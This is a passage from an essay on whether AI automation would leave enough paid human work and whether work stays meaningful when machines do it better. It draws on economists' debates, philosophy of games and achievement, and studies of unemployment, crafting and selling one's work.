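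Trammell replied in a comment on Imas's essay that the rich have spent more than the poor on artisans and performers since the Dark Ages, yet people are now hundreds of times richer on average and spend almost nothing on human performers. The budget of a rich man in medieval England would have been a poor guide to how an American on $40,000 spends money today. Similarly, the billionaires of 2026 may spend on people only because nobody has yet invented the things they would rather have.

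Imas replied that medieval lords had no factory goods to choose from, whereas today's billionaires choose human work over excellent machine-made alternatives. The distinction is fair but doesn't fully answer Trammell's objection, because AI could produce alternatives that today's billionaires have never seen.

The craft cases mostly favour Trammell. Japan grew rich, but its traditional crafts still lost four-fifths of their workers. Sound film was a new product of the kind Trammell describes, and audiences grew while cinema musicians lost their jobs. Swiss watches are the best example of buyers returning to an older product, but the buyers were rich people from around the world, and many paid mainly for the brand. Imas could reply that most people are still not rich enough, but unless Imas specifies how rich they would have to be, no decline in craft employment could count against the argument.

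### Care and teaching compared with craft

Imas has a stronger reply, which is to look beyond performers and craftspeople to relational work, including education, care and hospitality. Imas counts nearly 50 million Americans in relational work, roughly three in ten workers, so these jobs would have to grow by about 30 million to employ more than half. Arts, entertainment and recreation would have to grow far more. Trammell reports that the sector accounts for 1.1 per cent of American GDP, and its wages for less than 0.6 per cent. Wages across the whole economy are about 60 per cent of GDP, so the sector's wages would have to reach about a hundred times their present share to replace them all.

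But many of those 50 million people do work that machines can't yet do, and their customers may not care whether a person does it. In the interview with Patel, Imas described a doctor who fills in insurance forms, calls drug companies and spends only part of the day with patients. AI could take over the other tasks, leaving the doctor to explain the diagnosis and offer support.

Whether this saves jobs depends on how employers use the hours AI frees. Suppose a clinic's staff spend 30 per cent of their time with patients, and AI takes over the rest of their work. The clinic could keep all its staff and give each patient more than three times as much attention, or it could give the same attention and dismiss seven workers in ten. Starbucks made the first kind of choice, but a clinic with an overstretched budget might make the second.

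Nobody knows how much people would pay to keep a human in most of these jobs. Imas told Patel that economists lack the data, and suggested asking people to compare a fully automated service with one in which a person still does a single task. He conceded that his account fails if human presence adds too little value, or adds value in too few jobs. The bids for art prints provide some evidence, but a print is very different from a year of schooling or a stay in a nursing home.

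The person who receives care often isn't the one who pays for it. *Shrinking capitalism* (2020) notes that much of the work in rich economies involves knowledge and care, and that more than half of all work there is in the public sector or unpaid. A patient may badly want a human nurse, but in many countries a health ministry decides how many to hire. It might prefer cheaper machines, or voters might insist on people. Either way, household spending won't determine how many nurses have jobs. If AI gave people more free time, more of them might also look after their own parents unpaid, which could be good for everyone involved but would create no jobs.

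Pay is another problem. Chicago Booth Review's *Can We Build a Middle Class Without Factories?* (2026) presents the economist Dani Rodrik's argument that service jobs will have to anchor the economy, even though society ranks them lowest in both pay and respect. Imas gave Patel the example of American telephone operators, who found other jobs at lower pay after machines took over their work between 1920 and 1940.

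### Why a few stars earn so much

In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen explained why some markets produce superstars. When one performer can serve a huge audience at little extra cost, people choose the performer they like best, and someone only slightly less popular may earn far less.

Suppose a million people each spend £10 a year on music. If they can hear it only in person, a thousand singers might each perform for a thousand people and earn £10,000. With recordings, everybody can listen to their favourites. If ten stars take 90 per cent of the money, they earn £900,000 each, and the other 990 singers get about £1,010 each. Average pay is still £10,000, and the public still spends £10 million on human singers, but most of the singers can no longer make a living.

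Trammell compares musicians to horses. People still breed racehorses, but they keep far fewer horses than when they needed them for transport, and wages could likewise fall for everyone except a few outstanding performers. A strong preference for human performers would not prevent this, because fans can all listen to the same ten people. Chess is already like this, with only 26 players winning more than $100,000 in 2025.

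Most musicians have better prospects playing at weddings or teaching the piano than recording, though local bands and teachers would still need customers with money to spend.

### Who could afford to buy

The Irish Times columnist who bought the carpenter's chopping board worries that a small group at the top may keep most of the gains from automation. Everyone else would then have to compete to please them. That world would be much less pleasant than one in which people shop at each other's craft stalls, even if both worlds had the same number of jobs.

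Pay would depend on how much machine owners spend on human services and how much workers spend on each other's. In an invented economy of 1,000 adults, ten own all the machines and earn £50 million a year from them. They spend a tenth of this, £5 million, on services from the other 990, who spend half of what they earn on each other's services and the rest on machine-made goods. The £5 million therefore creates another £2.5 million of work, then £1.25 million, and so on, for a total of £10 million, or about £10,100 per worker.

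The money runs out because half of it goes back to the owners in each round of spending. Patel makes this point about any economy where people serve one another but also need what machines make. For example, people can't all get rich by giving each other piano lessons if they have to buy their food from someone who doesn't want lessons.

If the machines earn their owners ten times as much and the owners spend the same share of their income on human work, average pay rises to about £101,000. But if they find better things to buy and spend only a hundredth of their income on human work, average pay stays at £10,100 and the labour share falls from 17 per cent to 2 per cent.

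Owners might also save instead of spending. Patel noted that Mark Zuckerberg hires martial arts instructors but keeps most of his wealth in Meta shares. If robots build the next data centre, investing in it pays no human builders. Trammell added that the people who most like to reinvest will end up with most of the wealth, so their preferences will count for more over time. Imas replied that tycoons have usually ended up spending their money, for example on libraries, and that they would invest less if returns fell. But he had no answer to the possibility that a few who kept reinvesting could own enough to dominate the economy.

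Governments can change who pays for human work. If the government of the invented economy taxed the owners £10 million a year and spent it on teachers and nurses, average pay would triple to about £30,300, provided the owners cut their spending on machine-made goods rather than on human work. Those jobs would not depend on whether the ten owners cared about having people do them.

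## Whether work stays meaningful when a machine does it better

A government that can tax machine owners to pay for nurses could also give everyone an income. Whether people would then live well depends on what work gives them besides money, and on whether they could get those things from activities that machines do better.

### What Amodei and Musk expect

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei writes that it is "very likely a mistake" to think a task has no meaning just because an AI could do it better. Most people aren't the best in the world at anything, and this doesn't seem to bother them much. Amodei likes video games, swimming and cycling up mountains, although other people are far better at them and nobody pays him. He thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships. People who want to accomplish something could still spend years on a difficult project, as people do today when they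 start companies or try to become Hollywood actors.

Amodei also concedes that people can still contribute to the economy today and may get meaning from that, so they might not stay content with being second best once they can no longer contribute. He finds the economic question harder than the one about meaning, and says he kept the passage short because he lacks clear answers. His later essay *The Adolescence of Technology* lists "work and meaning" among the areas where the earlier essay had suggested AI could bring enormous advances. That is a bolder claim than the earlier essay's main argument, which is that meaning can survive.

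Elon Musk made a similar prediction at an investment forum in Washington in November 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that he expects work to become optional within 10 to 20 years, like playing a sport or a video game. He compared having a job to growing vegetables in the back yard, which is much harder than buying them, though "some people still do it because they like growing vegetables". He added that getting to that point would take "a lot of work" (Fox Business' *Elon Musk predicts work will be 'optional' in coming decades*).

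Gardening is a good comparison for amateur pottery but a poor one for nursing, because nobody depends on a hobby gardener's vegetables the way patients depend on a nurse. Today's gardeners are also the people who enjoy it, since those who hated digging could stop once shops sold vegetables. Their pleasure therefore doesn't show how everyone else would feel about optional work.

### Games and achievements

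The philosopher Bernard Suits defended effort that nobody needs in *The Grasshopper* (1978). He defined a game as having a goal, such as getting a ball into a hole, and rules that forbid the easiest way of reaching it, such as carrying the ball there. The players accept these rules because they want to play. Danaher (2019) sums this up in *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* as a "voluntary triumph over unnecessary obstacles". The rules of chess likewise forbid the easy method of using an engine, so a stronger engine does not change the game.

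In *The Grasshopper*, Suits imagines a utopia where machines supply everything and people have only games left to play. One inhabitant builds a house by hand because he wants something to do. But Suits doubted that this could last indefinitely. At the end of the book, the title character has a vision in which the people of utopia decide that a life of games is hardly worth living. They persuade themselves that handmade houses are better than the machines' houses, and finally they ban the machines.

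Gwen Bradford, in *Achievement* (2015), defines an achievement as a difficult process that competently produces a result. Difficulty depends on how much effort the process takes, and competence means understanding what you are doing well enough that success isn't luck. The result can be worthless. Climbing a mountain is an achievement even if a cable car goes to the top. On this view, a person's achievement is no smaller because a machine can easily get the same result.

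Danaher argues that a life of games would be better than a working life. He accepts that some people love their jobs, but thinks employment as a system gives bosses too much power, leaves workers insecure and takes over their free time. His main argument about craft is that blacksmiths, furniture makers and chess masters find satisfaction in mastering something difficult, and having to make money from it forces them to compromise. They could pursue mastery best in a world where nobody had to sell anything. Danaher points out that nobody needs a hand-forged sword now, so smithing is already close to being a game, except that some smiths still do it for money.

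Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, are more worried about people who keep their jobs. They judge an achievement by four things:

- how valuable the result is
- how much the person contributed to it, leaving luck aside
- what it cost them in effort, time and attention
- how freely they chose to do it

Automation can reduce the first three without putting anyone out of work. An engineer who designs a car for robots to build may still achieve a lot, but the mechanics who maintain the robots contribute less directly, and workers who assemble a car that an algorithm designed mostly follow orders. Amazon's warehouse staff already walk routes that software plans.

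Danaher and Nyholm suggest some remedies but see problems with each. Employers could give workers more independence, though this means little to someone whose job is stapling paper. A factory could have people carve decorations on machine-made furniture, if customers want them. Workers could take pride in what the whole team produces, though this may feel empty to those with marginal roles. Or people could look for achievement in hobbies, but machines may spread into those too.

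In reply, Scripter's *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (2024) distinguishes two claims. The weak one is that automation may remove some achievements, and the strong one is that it may leave people with fewer chances for achievement overall. The weak claim is clearly true. Mathematicians who had hoped to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, for example, have lost that chance. The strong claim is much harder to establish, because AI also lets people attempt things they couldn't before. Someone who never learned to program can now build an app, though they may contribute so little that it hardly counts as their achievement.

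Nick Bostrom considers a more extreme future in *Deep Utopia* (2024), where technology makes many hobbies unnecessary as well as jobs. If a pill kept people fit and a device could put a language into the brain, people would have no practical reason to exercise or study languages. Bostrom thinks they could still enjoy themselves and set themselves artificial goals, as people do in games. Traditions and other people might also give them reasons to make an effort. For example, if a bride wants her brother to sing at her wedding, a robot with a better voice can't do it for him.

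### How a weaver and two chess players would fare

All these views predict that little changes for a chess amateur, and the growth of online chess supports them. But none predicts Sam Kahn's complaint that engines spoiled the conversation after the game. That conversation was part of why he played, even though it isn't in the rules of chess and nobody would call it an achievement.

The champion is a harder case. On Suits's and Bradford's accounts, a title won against other people should be worth as much as before. Danaher and Nyholm open their paper with Lee Sedol's despair, yet by their own four tests his victories over human opponents lost no value when AlphaGo beat him. He seems to have wanted to be the best of all players and to discover moves nobody knew, which these tests don't measure. Their account does fit his later objection to copying from an answer key, since a player who memorises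 a program's opening has contributed less to it. The professional game also supports Danaher's argument that money distorts a craft, since professionals would risk their income by switching KataGo off, while amateurs are free to do so.

Weavers are the hardest case for the optimists. By Suits's definition, someone who weaves by hand for pleasure is playing a game, but a British weaver of the 1830s who worked 16 hours a day to buy food was not. Bradford would presumably count a difficult piece of cloth as an achievement however poor its maker was, which suggests that achievement isn't enough for a good life. Danaher could reply that an income would have freed the weavers to enjoy their looms. E.P. Thompson thought they valued their independence highly, so it may have, but nobody tried it. Danaher and Nyholm's account best fits the weavers who left home to mind power looms, because they still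 helped to make cloth but the machine did the part that had been their achievement.

In Bostrom's view, whether work stays meaningful depends on whether anyone has a reason to want the effort itself. Chess fans do, but most buyers of plain cotton didn't, so the weaver would have needed another reason for the effort. None of the cases tests the more extreme part of his argument, because no pill can yet turn a chess player into a grandmaster.

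### Being needed

Other people don't usually depend on someone's hobby. The weaver's cloth kept people warm and the wages fed a family, whereas an amateur's scarf warms fewer people and earns much less. Danaher considers the objection that people would lead lesser lives if they left science and the relief of suffering to machines. He replies that a good life has many parts, and that the skills and friendships people develop in games are real. He adds that people may have a duty to let machines take over some tasks, since it would be wrong to insist on driving if self-driving cars were safer.

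A nurse whose patients would do better with a machine also has a duty to step aside, but that duty doesn't make the nurse's loss any smaller.

Most workers think their jobs are useful. In *Socially Useless Jobs* (2019), Robert Dur and Max van Lent analysed surveys of about 100,000 workers in 47 countries and found that around 8 per cent thought their job was useless to society and another 17 per cent weren't sure. A large majority cared about having a useful job, and those who thought theirs was useless were less satisfied with it. Other things matter too. Milena Nikolova and Femke Cnossen (2020) found that independence, competence and good relationships at work explained about 60 per cent of the variation in how meaningful European workers found their jobs, while pay explained little. A choir or a chess club can offer all three. Both studies report correlations, and cheerful people may rate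 everything about their jobs more highly.

### What unemployment takes away

In the early 1930s the social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village where the only large employer, a textile factory, had closed. They called the villagers' new free time a "tragic gift", because people's days lost their structure and their spirits sank. *Heterogeneities in the latent functions of employment* quotes Jahoda's later statement that unemployed people "do not enjoy their 'leisure'".

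She concluded from this and other work that a job provides five things besides pay: daily structure, contact with people outside the family, status, regular activity, and collective purpose, by which she meant a sense of being useful to others. She thought hobbies and volunteering could supply some of these but rarely enough.

Danaher would disagree with Jahoda, who thought most people need outside goals to motivate them. He thinks idleness can make people freer because they no longer have to live by other people's expectations. He cites basic income experiments in which people did not become idle. But those experiments mostly lasted a few years, in places where participants' friends and neighbours still went to work.

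Paul, Scholl and colleagues (2023), in *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health*, tested Jahoda's theory by pooling 106 studies, mostly from Australia, North America and Western Europe. The table shows how far unemployed and retired people scored below employed people on each of the theory's five psychological needs, in standard deviations.

| | Unemployed | Retired |
|---|---|---|
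| Collective purpose | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Status | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Social contact | 0.39 | 1.05 |
| Activity | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Time structure | 0.59 | No clear gap |

A gap of 0.45 means that the average unemployed person feels less useful than about two-thirds of employed people. Retired people are especially relevant to a future with little paid work, because people rarely think less of them for not having a job. Their status is nearly as high as workers', but their gap in purpose is about as large as unemployed people's, though studies that compared the two groups directly found retired people somewhat better off. If most people stopped working, the shame of unemployment might fade while the feeling of not being useful remained. But retired people are older and more often ill or widowed, and only a few studies included them.

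Homemakers are a more hopeful example. They had no statistically significant gap on any of the five measures, and they reported more purpose than unemployed people. Paul and colleagues suggest that many are on parental leave and still feel attached to their jobs. A simpler explanation is that their children need them. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable gap, but it gives some reason to think people can feel needed without a wage.

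Of Jahoda's five non-financial benefits of work, collective purpose correlated most strongly with mental health, at 0.31. The five benefits and money together accounted for 19 per cent of the differences in mental health between people, and money was the strongest predictor. These findings don't prove that losing purpose makes people ill, because depression can make people feel useless and can also lead them to lose their jobs. They also don't show how people would feel if a machine took over their work and everyone else was better off for it.

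### Whether making things helps

In a 2019–20 survey of 7,182 adults in England, about 37 per cent had done some art or craft in the past year, such as painting, knitting, woodwork or artistic photography. Keyes, Gradidge and colleagues (2024), in *Creating arts and crafting positively predicts subjective wellbeing*, compared them with the rest, adjusting for age, gender, health, employment and local deprivation. The makers rated the things in their lives 0.22 points more worthwhile on a scale from 0 to 10. They were also slightly happier and more satisfied, but no less anxious or lonely.

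The difference of 0.22 is about an eighth of a standard deviation, and crafting accounted for less than half a per cent of the variation in people's answers. Keyes and colleagues point out that this difference is larger than the 0.14 associated with having a job. That comparison is limited because the people without jobs included contented pensioners and students as well as people who had been looking for work for months. Keyes and colleagues also note that the results are only correlations. People who already find life worthwhile may be more likely to take up crafting.

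Controlled studies could give better evidence, but they tend to be small. *The role of arts engagement in reducing cognitive decline*, a review of research on older people, describes a study that compared 17 people who did ceramics with 31 who had no organised activity. The ceramics group gained more in their sense of mastery and interest in life, though they became no less lonely. A group of 12 who did creative writing showed no such gains.

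### What a sale adds besides money

In *Sales and Self*, Schnurr, Fuchs and colleagues (2022) studied whether selling what you make brings happiness beyond the money. They first surveyed 828 people who sold their own products. Those whose sales had recently grown were happier with their lives as makers, even after the researchers adjusted for income from sales and expected profits. This too is a correlation, but the team followed the survey with experiments.

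In one experiment, 347 people each drew a superhero defeating the coronavirus and were paid $1.50 whether or not the drawing sold. A week later, they were randomly told either that it had sold or that it hadn't, and they rated their happiness as a maker out of 7.

| | Sold | Unsold |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers chose their drawings | 6.21 | 3.37 |
| Buyers got a drawing at random | 5.84 | 3.98 |

When buyers chose for themselves, a sale was evidence that the drawing was good, and the makers of drawings that sold also felt more skilled. But nearly two-thirds of the difference remained when the buyer had not chosen the drawing. Schnurr and colleagues speculate that people may like knowing that someone else has and enjoys a thing they made. If so, makers get a little of what Jahoda called collective purpose, as well as reassurance about their skill. Part of the effect may just be that makers were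 pleased to get good news.

These results count against Danaher's case for craft without commerce. Having to sell can spoil a craft, but a world where nobody bought handmade things would remove a source of satisfaction. Other kinds of recognition could replace much of that satisfaction. In another experiment, people wrote slogans for posters at an event, where guests could either buy a poster or show that they liked it. A sale raised happiness by 2.34 points compared with no sale, and a like raised it by 1.83 points compared with no like. Exhibitions and clubs might therefore give amateurs most of the satisfaction they would get from customers.

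Failing to sell work lowers people's happiness more than selling it raises it. Schnurr and colleagues asked 384 people to write T-shirt slogans and offered only some of the slogans for sale. People whose slogan sold later rated their happiness at 5.87, compared with 4.97 for those whose slogan was never offered and 3.37 for those whose slogan was offered but didn't sell. On these figures, offering work for sale raises average happiness only if more than 64 per cent of it sells. Few new sellers could expect that on a marketplace full of cheap machine-made goods. The experiments measured feelings just after people learned the outcome, so a potter with years of experience might be less upset by a week of poor sales.

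The makers in these experiments were not told that a machine could have done the job better. Researchers could test the effect of knowing this by telling half the makers that their buyer had turned down a better machine-made version at the same price. If those makers were at least as happy with the sale as the other half, being wanted by a buyer could partly make up for no longer being needed.
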